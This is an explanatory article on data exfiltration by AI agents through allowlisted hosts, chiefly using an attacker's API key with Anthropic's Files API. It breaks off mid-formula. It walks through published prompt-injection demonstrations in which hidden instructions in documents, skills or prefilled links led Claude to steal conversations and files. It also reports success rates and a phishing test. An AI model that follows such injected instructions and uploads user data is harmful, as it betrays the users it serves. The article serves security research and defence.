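# How an AI agent can leak data through an allowed domain with an attacker's API key

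## Agents, sandboxes and egress allowlists

An AI agent is a language model that reads material, runs code and calls tools to carry out a task. Often no person reads the code before it runs, so companies that sell agents usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a virtual machine. The sandbox limits which files the code can access and which computers it can contact. An egress allowlist usually restricts outgoing connections ("egress") to listed hosts, and a proxy refuses all others. The list exists mainly to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it.

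An egress allowlist approves hosts, but one host can serve many unrelated customers. If an approved service accepts any customer's API key, an attacker who gets instructions in front of the agent can have it use the attacker's key to send data to the attacker's account on that service. The request passes the allowlist check because the host is approved.

### Why the code runs in a sandbox

Most of the public documentation concerns coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A typical job looks small, such as fixing a failing test or upgrading a software library, then proposing the change to the team. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), which describes a sandbox built for such jobs, points out that the agent needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that each of these is also a way to do damage. For instance, an agent that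 can read a credential can also send it somewhere.

The older safeguard was to ask the user. Claude Code starts out read-only and requests permission before it changes a file or runs most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how people who click "approve" all day stop looking at what they approve. Sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use, but that figure doesn't measure how many leaks the sandbox stopped.

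According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, Claude Code applies its permission rules to the text of a command before running it. The operating system enforces the sandbox on the process while the command runs, so the boundary holds even if the command does more than its name suggests.

A sandboxed agent may still have access to sensitive data. On a user's own machine, Claude Code's sandbox by default lets commands write only to the working directory but read nearly the whole computer, including the usual locations of SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. Commands also inherit any credentials in environment variables. Anthropic tells users how to block both kinds of access, but under the defaults, protecting this data depends heavily on network restrictions.

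### Why the sandbox still needs a network

The simplest network policy is to give the agent no network access, but few people settle for that, as the engineer simedw explains in *How to force AI agents to use an egress proxy*. Unless the model runs locally, the agent has to call the model provider's API, the interface through which software sends requests to the model. It also has to fetch documentation, copy public code from hosts such as GitHub, and install packages from public registries of software libraries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

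OpenAI runs tasks in the cloud version of Codex in two phases. The setup phase has network access and installs the dependencies that the user specified. The agent phase is offline by default. OpenAI makes configured secrets available only during setup. This design suits tasks whose requirements the user knows in advance. If the agent finds out halfway through that it needs another library, it can't download it unless someone has given it network access.

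### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows them. Simon Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) traces the problem to the way language models take in text. The user's request, a web page and an email all become part of one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell which instructions it should follow. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. He distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which someone tricks a model into saying something embarrassing. The victim of prompt injection is typically the user, who has done nothing unusual.

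An agent becomes dangerous, on Willison's account, when it combines three capabilities:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate externally, by which the data can leave

He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. The first two are hard to give up because access to private data is often the reason for having the tool, and untrusted content arrives with every web page, email and bug report.

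Filters that detect malicious instructions offer limited protection. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security because attackers can keep rephrasing their instructions. Anthropic also acknowledges that any probabilistic defence, including its own approval classifier, will miss some cases.

The remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave. Willison lists fourteen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which he had seen this kind of attack between April 2023 and February 2025. He reports that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the specific route the data took. An egress allowlist closes every route except the few the operator permits, rather than closing them one at a time as researchers find them.

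Anthropic wrote in 2025 that network isolation "prevents a prompt-injected Claude from leaking sensitive information". *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026), from the security company PromptArmor, claims only that exfiltration will probably fail if the agent cannot reach a domain the attacker controls. Both statements assume that an attacker needs his own domain to receive data.

### One request through an ordinary proxy

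A forward proxy is a server that makes outgoing connections on behalf of other machines. The allowlist works only if the proxy is the only way out. simedw shows that setting the environment variables that point programs at a proxy is not enough, because a program can ignore them and connect directly. His production setup adds firewall rules that drop every packet not addressed to the proxy. It also removes DNS, the system that turns hostnames into network addresses, because an agent can send data out in the names it looks up. Ghosh cites a real case, reported by OpenAI in September 2026, in which a research agent tunnelled through DNS to an outside chatbot.

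Suppose the proxy is the only exit from the sandbox, and a program inside sends an HTTPS request to Anthropic's API. HTTPS is ordinary web traffic (HTTP) inside an encrypted TLS connection. The request goes through these steps.

1. The program connects to the proxy and sends a short, readable message: the word CONNECT, then a host and a port, here api.anthropic.com and 443.
2. The proxy looks for that hostname on the allowlist. If the name is missing, the proxy returns an error and the attempt ends.
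3. If the name is there, the proxy opens a connection to the host and reports success. From then on it copies bytes in both directions. This is the tunnel.
4. Through the tunnel, the program and the server carry out the TLS handshake. The program's first message normally includes the server's name in readable form. The server presents a certificate to prove its identity, and the two ends agree on encryption keys that the proxy does not have.
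5. The program encrypts the actual HTTP request and sends it. The proxy passes it along as a run of unreadable bytes.

The allow decision therefore comes at step 2, before the program has sent any part of the request proper.

| Part of the exchange | Can the proxy read it? |
| --- | --- |
| Host and port in the CONNECT message | Yes |
| Server name in the TLS handshake | Yes, unless the program encrypts it |
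| Amount and timing of traffic | Yes |
| Method and path (which operation, on what) | No |
| Headers, including the API key | No |
| Body, including any uploaded file | No |

Anthropic states that Claude Code's built-in proxy allows or blocks connections based on the requested hostname and does not inspect TLS traffic. It leaves users responsible for allowing only trusted domains. Organisations that want to inspect the traffic can use their own proxy to decrypt it.

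One known weakness of step 2 is that the program supplies the hostname and may supply a false one. In domain fronting, the program names an approved host outside the encrypted request and addresses a different one inside it, which can work when both hosts sit behind the same infrastructure. Ghosh's proxy partly counters this by requiring the server name in the handshake to match the CONNECT message. A leak that uses an attacker's API key doesn't need a false hostname. The program names api.anthropic.com and connects to it, so it passes every check on the name.

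### What an API key selects

All this matters more on a shared service, because the host doesn't determine who receives the data. Customers send their requests to the same address, and the service tells them apart by API key, a secret string that it issues to each customer. The customer's software includes the key in every request. Anthropic's API expects it in the x-api-key header, which the proxy cannot read.

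When the request arrives, the service looks up the key. The lookup authenticates the caller by confirming that the sender holds a valid key. It also selects the account, the customer's separate space on the service, where the service stores any file the request uploads. Two uploads of the same file to the same host and path can end up in different customers' storage because the header containing the key differs.

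In this attack, the attacker gives the agent his own API key so that he can collect whatever the agent uploads with it. The trade outlet Forkast describes this in its account of the Anthropic case, in which Claude called Anthropic's Files API with a key from a malicious file. The more familiar risk is theft of the user's key, which many sandbox designs try to prevent by keeping that key away from the agent.

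An ordinary firewall or proxy cannot distinguish between the two keys. As simedw puts it, allowing api.anthropic.com on port 443 means allowing "every model, every operation, every credential".

### What vendors allow by default

Vendors differ considerably in what an agent can reach by default. The table lists the defaults in their documentation as of mid-2026.

| Agent | Reachable by default | Where to change it |
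| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude chat, running code | Package managers on individual plans; nothing on Enterprise | Capabilities page in the settings |
| Claude Code on the user's machine | No domain; the user approves each new one | `allowedDomains` in the sandbox settings |
| Claude Code in the cloud | The "Trusted" list | Network access field of each cloud environment |
| Codex in the cloud | Nothing, once the agent takes over | Agent internet access, per environment |
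| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list | "Internet access" tab, per organisation or repository |

The row for Claude chat leaves out the Team plan because Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* gives that plan's default as off in one passage and as package managers only in another. The same help page warns that an attacker could trick Claude into reading sensitive data from a connected source and sending it out through the sandbox.

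The longest of these lists belongs to Claude Code in the cloud. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* sets out the whole "Trusted" list, which includes:

- api.anthropic.com
- the code hosts github.com, gist.github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org
- the package registries registry.npmjs.org and pypi.org, with their counterparts for a dozen or so other languages
- the cloud platforms \*.amazonaws.com and \*.googleapis.com, where the asterisk matches every subdomain
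- monitoring services such as \*.sentry.io and \*.datadoghq.com

Codex users who turn on internet access can choose a preset allowlist called "Common dependencies". OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists about 70 domains in the preset, including github.com, npmjs.org and pypi.org, but also google.com and azure.com. Users can also restrict requests to the GET, HEAD and OPTIONS methods, which blocks ordinary uploads.

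GitHub describes its recommended list by category (operating-system packages, container registries, language registries, certificate authorities, browser downloads), and its reference page lists the entries, such as ghcr.io, \*.docker.io and \*.githubusercontent.com. Administrators may add a whole domain or a single path on a host. Enforcing a path rule for HTTPS requires something that can read inside the encrypted request, which the ordinary proxy above cannot do. Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, has a similar example policy that allows registry.npmjs.org, pypi.org and \*.githubusercontent.com and denies the rest. Team administrators can set Cursor's list for everyone from a dashboard.

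These allowlists do not cover all of an agent's network traffic. GitHub's firewall applies only to processes that Copilot starts through its command-line tool. It does not cover servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. In Claude Code's cloud version, traffic from MCP connectors goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the sandbox's allowlist.

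The model provider's own API is hard to leave off an allowlist, because the agent stops working without it. In the cloud, Claude Code stays connected to the Anthropic API even when the user sets network access to "None". Docker's *Policies* describes a "Locked Down" setting for the company's agent sandboxes that blocks everything, including api.anthropic.com. The user must then explicitly allow whatever the agent needs, which for an agent that runs on Claude will ordinarily include api.anthropic.com.

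## The uploads to an attacker's Anthropic account, 2025 to 2026

In October 2025, even a Claude setting named after package managers had api.anthropic.com on its allowlist. The security researcher Johann Rehberger used this entry to make Claude upload a user's data to someone else's Anthropic account. The security companies PromptArmor, in January 2026, and Oasis Security, in March, got the same result in other circumstances, and none of the three had to break out of the sandbox.

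### Rehberger's finding in claude.ai

Rehberger published his finding in *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red. It concerns the Code Interpreter, the part of Anthropic's chat product claude.ai that writes and runs code during a conversation. Anthropic had recently given it network access. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026), this code runs on Anthropic's servers, in a container that lasts for one session and has no access to the files on the user's computer. An attacker could still steal other data, because Claude could search the user's past conversations and read any documents and connected services the user had given it.

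Rehberger first looked up which domains the default setting, "Package managers only", allowed. Anthropic's documentation described the setting as a way for Claude to install software from places such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. The first entry on the short list was api.anthropic.com, which isn't a package manager. He wondered whether an attacker who had hijacked someone's conversation could use that entry to reach the attacker's own Anthropic account.

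He first thought of sending the stolen text through the API for chat messages, then found that the Files API suited the purpose better. It stores whole files on Anthropic's servers so that a customer can use them with Claude later. The account's owner can see the files in the Console, Anthropic's web dashboard for API customers, and can retrieve them through the API.

His demonstration went as follows.

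1. The attacker prepares a document that contains instructions for Claude and an API key from the attacker's own Anthropic account.
2. The user gives the document to Claude and asks for a summary.
3. Claude reads the document, follows the instructions and looks up the user's latest conversation, using a memory feature that Anthropic had just introduced.
4. Claude saves the conversation as a file in the sandbox.
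5. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file through the Files API with the attacker's key.
6. The attacker refreshes the list of files in his Console, finds the new one and opens it in a chat.

The allowlist applied only at step 5, where it permitted the connection. The upload did not use the user's own credentials. Rehberger cites the Files API documentation for a limit of 30 MB per upload and adds that an attacker can upload several files. A text conversation is far smaller than that, so the limit would hardly have hindered this theft.

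The attack worked the first time Rehberger tried it, but he hadn't recorded that attempt and couldn't repeat it for a long while afterwards. Claude refused the instructions, especially when they included an API key in plain text. Rehberger tried several ways of disguising them, with unreliable results, before he found a version that Claude followed. He withheld the exact text from publication. He doesn't say how many attempts he made, so readers can't calculate a success rate. His eventual success shows that a patient attacker could get past the refusals. An attacker could also rehearse on his own Claude account, where a refusal would only delay him.

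Rehberger thought the instructions could also come from an MCP server or a backdoor in the model, rather than from a document. He suspected that other domains on the same list would permit similar uploads. He also warned that access to an outside service often lets an attacker send further commands to a hijacked agent as well as collect data from it.

### Model safety or security

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform where companies receive vulnerability reports. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, saying the issue was out of scope under its policy because it was a matter of model safety.

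That changed within five days. In an update dated 30 October, Rehberger wrote that Anthropic had confirmed that such data exfiltration vulnerabilities were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He passed on the explanation that this was a "process hiccup". SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic reversed its decision after he had gone public. SecurityWeek also asked the company whether it planned a mitigation, but the article includes no answer.

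The label mattered because a company that treats the leak as model behaviour will try to make Claude better at ignoring instructions in documents, while one that treats it as a security flaw will change what the sandbox can send.

Anthropic gave little reasoning in its reply to Rehberger, but there is a fair case for its first answer. The upload happens only if the model follows the attacker's instructions, and Claude's refusals stopped many of Rehberger's attempts. Anthropic had also warned users of the general risk and recommended that they watch Claude work and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

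Rehberger traced the flaw to the default network configuration. He distinguished safety, which protects users from accidents, from security, which protects them from adversaries. The upload was a security problem because an attacker caused it. He proposed that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account, which would block the upload even if the attacker's instructions persuaded Claude. He had little faith in the advice to watch Claude and suggested that relying on it was dangerous. He also thought users might assume that "Package managers only" was secure because of its name.

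Rehberger's argument is stronger. Anthropic had recommended network isolation for Claude Code as a safeguard against prompt injection. If the safeguard fails during a prompt injection, pointing out that the model also failed is a poor defence of it. Anthropic later came to a similar view. Its May 2026 article discusses the Cowork leak as a failure of containment, its term for limits on what an agent can do.

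### PromptArmor's demonstration in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, on 12 January 2026. It is built on the same foundations as Claude Code but intended for people who don't program. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that it was at first a research preview for Max subscribers who used a Mac. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. The code Claude writes runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer.

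The virtual machine could contact only a list of domains. Because api.anthropic.com was on it, the attack from October still worked.

PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* two days after the release. In the demonstration, the victim connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates. He also uploads a "skill", a file that tells Claude how to do a particular kind of task. People share skills online, and this one comes from the attacker. It contains hidden instructions and the attacker's API key.

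The victim then asked Claude to analyse his files using the skill. Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded the largest file it could find, a loan estimate, through the Files API with the attacker's key. The attacker could then ask Claude questions from his own account about the document, which contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

A skill is a hard case for Claude because skills are meant to give it instructions. Commands in a document that someone wants summarised are more suspicious. PromptArmor says that an ordinary document would have worked too, and that web pages or MCP servers could have carried the same instructions.

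The Cowork attack was also more serious because PromptArmor took a file from the victim's own disk, whereas Rehberger's claude.ai attack had taken a conversation that was already on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had kept the user's credentials out of Cowork's virtual machine, but this did not prevent the upload because the attacker supplied his own key.

Cowork never asked the victim to approve anything. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's users are mostly developers who can judge a shell command, but office workers usually can't, so Cowork's safety should depend less on permission prompts and more on a boundary that is always in force. Prompts also had a poor record in Claude Code, where users approved about 93% of them. But without a prompt, nothing else outside the model could stop the upload once the boundary failed.

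Anthropic promises in its safety guidance for Cowork users that Claude will ask for explicit permission before it permanently deletes a file. That rule doesn't cover uploads, which leave the original file in place. PromptArmor could see the whole request, including the attacker's API key, by expanding the command's record in Cowork's interface. A victim could have done the same, but would have had to know what to look for, and the file might already have been uploaded by then.

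PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model. It also tested Claude Opus 4.5, which it acknowledged was more resistant to injection. In that test, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, and Claude sent customer records to the attacker's account. PromptArmor featured the Haiku case because it was writing for everyday users rather than developers.

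The Opus test shows that the attack can also work on a strong model. PromptArmor doesn't report how many attempts either test took, so the results can't show which of the two models is more vulnerable. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* calls Opus 4.5 "highly vulnerable", but one reported success isn't enough to support that.

#### Anthropic's response in January 2026

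When Anthropic released Cowork, it warned users that the product carried unique risks because of its autonomy and internet access. It advised them not to give Claude access to sensitive local files, to limit internet access to sites they trusted, and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was giving this advice while encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where sensitive files are likely to be. It also agreed with Willison that it is unfair to ask people who don't program to spot a prompt injection. In *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026), Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace argued that people with technical knowledge can isolate an agent or avoid risky connections to other services, but that Cowork's intended users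 mostly don't know how. Anthropic conceded much of this when it later explained Cowork's design, accepting that such users shouldn't have to judge shell commands.

Apostol reports that by 16 January Anthropic had confirmed that it planned to update Cowork's virtual machine. The update was meant to reduce access to sensitive files and improve how the machine interacted with the API.

PromptArmor's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had acknowledged Rehberger's finding without fixing it. PromptArmor published more than eleven weeks after his report. Security Boulevard and Apostol both trace the original flaw to Claude Code, but Rehberger demonstrated it in claude.ai, as PromptArmor also says. The distinction matters when judging a fix, because Anthropic runs the three products in different environments and a change to one doesn't automatically protect the others.

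### The same upload in claude.ai, March 2026

Oasis Security, a company that sells tools for managing what AI agents can access, demonstrated the upload again in claude.ai. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) describes an attack that combined three flaws. One was the Files API upload, and the other two delivered instructions to Claude without a malicious document.

Claude.ai lets a link open a new chat with a prompt already filled in. Oasis found that such a prompt could contain hidden text, which Claude processed once the user pressed Enter. Because of a flaw in how claude.com redirected visitors, an attacker could put such a link behind a Google search ad that displayed a genuine claude.com address. The victim would only have to click the ad and send what looked like a normal prompt.

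The rest of the attack resembled Rehberger's. Claude searched the user's conversation history for sensitive information, wrote it to a file and uploaded the file with the attacker's key. This worked in a default session with no connected tools or services. Luz points out that an attacker could ask for conversations about a particular subject, such as a planned merger or a medical concern, or could let Claude decide what was sensitive.

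Oasis reported the flaws to Anthropic before publishing on 18 March 2026, nearly five months after Rehberger's report. By then Anthropic had fixed the prompt injection flaw, and Luz described the remaining issues as "currently being addressed". The fix closed one way of getting instructions to Claude, but an attacker could still use the upload through another, such as the document in Rehberger's demonstration.

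### Success rates and real victims

In all three cases, researchers staged the attack themselves. They showed that Claude can follow the attacker's instructions, that the network controls let the upload through, and that the attacker can read the result. PromptArmor and Oasis both sell products against such risks, so they have a commercial interest in alarming people, but there is little reason to doubt the central claim because Anthropic has since confirmed the upload in Cowork.

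It is much less clear how often the attack would succeed, because Rehberger, PromptArmor and Oasis don't say how many attempts failed. Researchers also tend to publish the version that worked, and a real attacker would face users with different files, requests and models.

None of these accounts reports a real victim. Apostol mentions a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage against dozens of organisations, but the group used Claude as its own tool and did not hijack another user's agent.

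The lack of known victims is only weak reassurance, because this kind of theft is hard to notice. Anthropic explains that once an injected agent has sent data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. Security software on the user's computer can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs and examine them afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is no substitute for live monitoring. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looked like one from any other API customer, so the theft was hard to detect there too. The original file also stays in place, so the victim doesn't find anything missing.

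### Anthropic's account of what failed

In a May 2026 article, Anthropic includes the Cowork leak among several risks it admits it missed. It credits an unnamed third party with the discovery. The details closely match PromptArmor's demonstration, except in how the malicious file arrived. In Anthropic's version the file was in the user's shared folder, while PromptArmor's victim uploaded it to Claude.

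Cowork can't function without Anthropic's API, so api.anthropic.com had to be on the allowlist. The proxy checked only the upload's destination. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now prefers to think of each entry as permission to use every function available at that domain.

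Anthropic also takes the case as evidence that the software a company builds for itself is often its weakest. The standard components had held up across its products, including the hypervisor, which separates the virtual machine from the rest of the computer. The custom allowlist proxy failed. But by Anthropic's description, the proxy applied its rule correctly. A widely used commercial proxy with the same rule would have approved the same request, so the case is better evidence against approving requests by hostname alone than against custom software.

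Claude repeatedly refused Rehberger's instructions, partly because they involved a readable API key. This fits badly with Anthropic's further claim in the article that the model's own defences couldn't have helped because there was nothing anomalous for them to catch. Claude often caught the attack, but an attacker can keep trying until Claude misses it. That is a stronger reason for wanting a limit outside the model than the one Anthropic gives.

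To fix the problem, Anthropic added a proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine that rejects any key except the session's own. Rehberger had proposed a similar restriction for claude.ai in October. The article describes the fix only for Cowork. The Oasis page about claude.ai, last updated on 27 May 2026, still listed every issue except the prompt injection flaw as being addressed.

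## Why approving a host does not settle who receives the data

Anthropic's fix for Cowork checks the API key because no list of hostnames could have distinguished the attacker's upload from a legitimate one.

### Three uploads and one allowlist

An HTTPS request has five parts that matter here: the host, the method (such as GET to fetch something or POST to send it), the path, the credential and the body. An egress allowlist tests only the host. If A is the set of approved hosts, the rule is

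> allow(request) = yes if host ∈ A, otherwise no

The account that receives the body depends on more than that:

> recipient(request) = r(host, path, credential)

When a file is uploaded to Anthropic's Files API, the path determines the operation, and the account that receives the file depends on the credential. On a code host such as GitHub, the path can also identify the recipient, because it includes the repository's owner and name.

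Suppose a program in the sandbox tries to upload the same loan estimate in three different requests.

| Request | Host | Method and path | Credential | Who receives the file | Allowlist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | api.anthropic.com | POST, file upload | The user's key | The user's account | Allows |
| 2 | api.anthropic.com | POST, file upload | The attacker's key | The attacker's account | Allows |
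| 3 | A server that the attacker runs | POST, file upload | None needed | The attacker, if it arrives | Refuses |

The allowlist blocks request 3, but it treats requests 1 and 2 the same because it checks only the host, which is identical in both. Any rule based only on the host must either allow both uploads or block both, and blocking both would stop an agent that runs on Claude from reaching its model.

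Approving a host is enough only when everyone who can receive data there is entitled to it. A company's internal server may meet that condition, but a public service where strangers can open accounts does not.

This failure differs from several better-known ones that Ghosh also considers:

- Domain fronting and similar tricks reach a host that isn't on the list, whereas this upload goes to exactly the host that the program named.
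- A DNS leak carries data in the lookup of a name, whereas this upload travels through a connection that the proxy approved.
- Theft of the victim's own key lets the attacker act as the victim, whereas here the victim's key can stay secret throughout.

Ghosh's sandbox has a defence against each of these. Ghosh nevertheless excludes from its guarantees "what an allowed host is sent".

### The premises behind the leak

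The leak depends on five premises.

1. The agent may follow text that an outsider wrote.
2. The agent can read valuable data.
3. An approved host opens accounts to anyone.
4. The program in the sandbox chooses which credential to send.
5. The filter tests only the host.

An agent that follows the attacker's text can put the user's data in a request to an approved host. The attacker has an account at that host, so he can supply his own API key, and the program can send that key instead of the user's. The proxy allows the request because the host is on its list, and the data goes to the attacker's account. This particular leak fails if any of these conditions does not hold.

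The first two premises are part of Willison's lethal trifecta. The other three explain how its remaining condition, a way to communicate externally, can be met even in a sandbox with an allowlist.

Agents can read valuable data, though an operator can limit how much. Cowork, for example, exposes little more than the folder the user selects. That limits the loss, but people select a folder because it contains the files they want to work on, so the exposed data can still be valuable.

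Whether the premise about accounts holds depends on the service. It holds for Anthropic's API, but designers can overlook it because they think of the model provider as a single recipient. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) describes an architecture for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The only outside host on its example allowlist is the model provider's. Podala Narasimha acknowledges that data can leave through this channel, but describes the risk as the provider receiving it and relies on contracts and data-residency rules to manage that risk.

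Those measures bind the provider but not another customer whose key the agent might use. The same paper assumes that an attacker who succeeds with an injection controls everything the agent does. The attacker could then presumably make the agent send a foreign credential, meaning a key or token issued for something other than the current session. Whether the attacker could collect any data this way depends on what the service stores or logs for the key's owner.

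A program can normally choose which credential it sends, because it can write any text in the header that carries the key. However, the operator can route requests through a different kind of proxy that checks or supplies the credential. The last two premises describe common designs, which an operator can change without waiting for better models.

### How often the model refuses

People who trust the model's own defences deny the first premise. They might say that a well-trained model will detect the attacker's instructions and not follow them.

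Recent models resist prompt injection most of the time. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts on the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a prompt injection test from the security company Gray Swan. When attackers had 100 attempts and could adjust their approach as they went, they succeeded in around 5–6% of cases.

Claude had been much easier to attack shortly before. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, one of the models that PromptArmor attacked in January 2026. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6%, and 100 attempts 63%.

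Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for newer models on Gray Swan's IPI benchmark.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Not given | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Not given | 20.0% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the document.

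These rates are low enough to prevent many attacks, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 9.5%. Gray Swan measured a lower rate of 5–6%, which suggests that the attempts aren't independent and that nearly every attack fails on some test cases. The chance still grows with repeated attempts. An attacker can also repeat the attack across victims. If 10,000 people gave a malicious document to their agents and the 0.1% rate applied to each, about ten would lose data.

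That calculation may make the defence look stronger than it is. A benchmark rate is an average over many attacks, most of which fail. A real attacker can test attacks beforehand and use only one that worked, which may succeed far more often than the average.

In an internal test at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work. One step in the prompt sent the employee's Amazon cloud credentials to an outside server. Anthropic ran the same prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

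Afterwards the researchers posted the prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the researchers added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

The phishing test isn't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the employee gave Claude the instructions himself and Claude had good reason to obey him. An allowlist would have stopped this theft, since the data went to an unapproved server. The test is still relevant because it shows that a single well-made prompt can work almost every time on a model with excellent average scores. The system card for Opus 5.5 gives some reason to worry about this route in particular, because without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

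Results also depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports a worse result for Opus 5, with attacks succeeding 10.0% of the time. The lowest rate was 2.4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and the average over the first 21 models was 34.9%. PromptArmor designed the benchmark and sells protection against such attacks, so its rates may be too high. Anthropic has an interest in reporting low rates. The gap between the two results for Opus 5 is a good reason not to treat either as the probability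 that a particular user will have a file stolen.

Anthropic says the model layer had nothing anomalous to catch in either the phishing test or the Cowork leak. This is persuasive for the phishing test, because Anthropic's classifiers compare what the agent does with what the user wants, and the user had asked for every step.

In the Cowork leak, by contrast, Claude used a key from someone else's document for an upload that the victim hadn't requested. The refusals that Rehberger described on Embrace The Red show that Claude sometimes reacts to this anomaly, so the model can help prevent the leak but can't guarantee that it won't happen.

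The same is true of a separate classifier that reviews the agent's commands. The one in Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of "overeager" actions, which go beyond what the user asked, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not in place of one.

Some researchers therefore plan for the model to fail. Podala Narasimha's first design principle is that the model is not a security boundary. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model like an untrusted user of an operating system, with the software around it deciding what it may do. The paper examines four open-source OpenClaw-type agents, which run on the user's own machine and accept third-party extensions. All four put trusted and untrusted text into the same context and enforced file access at the same privilege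 level at which they processed untrusted input.

### Whether the user notices

A person who reads each command before it runs could stop the upload. But Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which suggests that people often don't read commands that carefully.

The figure is weaker evidence than it looks because most of an agent's commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of them. The share of harmful commands that users approved would be a better measure, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Anthropic reports that experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted Claude more often while it worked.

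Reading an approval prompt carefully would not be enough to catch this upload. The prompt would show a command that sends a file to api.anthropic.com, which belongs to the company that makes the agent. The only visible sign of theft would be the API key, which Cowork's intended users would be unlikely to recognise as someone else's.

### Whether a scanner recognises the data

Many companies use data loss prevention software to search outgoing traffic for passwords, card numbers and other sensitive material. This software may seem like a natural addition to an allowlist because it examines the contents of a request, which an allowlist does not check.

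In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested some simple scanners as part of a larger experiment. They built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and placed a secret directly in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, which the agent fetched automatically. The page contained instructions to send the secret to a server that the researchers controlled.

The researchers put the instructions in one of four places on the page, delivered the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret either whole or in four fragments. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent sent at least one request to the researchers' server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). It sent none there in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

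In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's final answer showed no sign that anything had gone wrong. A user who read only that answer would not have noticed the attack, and scanning it for leaked secrets would not have caught it either.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the eight combinations of each kind, the share of runs in which any request reached the server fell from about 99% to 77%. Splitting also made each request harder to recognise. Lan and colleagues report that the first request contained sensitive information in 96.7% of runs when the agent sent the secret whole, and in 26.3% when it sent fragments.

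The exact size of that reduction is doubtful. For fragments, the paper reports a lower figure for the first three requests together (15.8%) than for the first request alone. That is impossible under the paper's definition, because any run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three.

The basic weakness is easier to establish from the rule that one of their scanners applies. It calculates the Shannon entropy of a value in a web address, a measure of how varied its characters are:

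> H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

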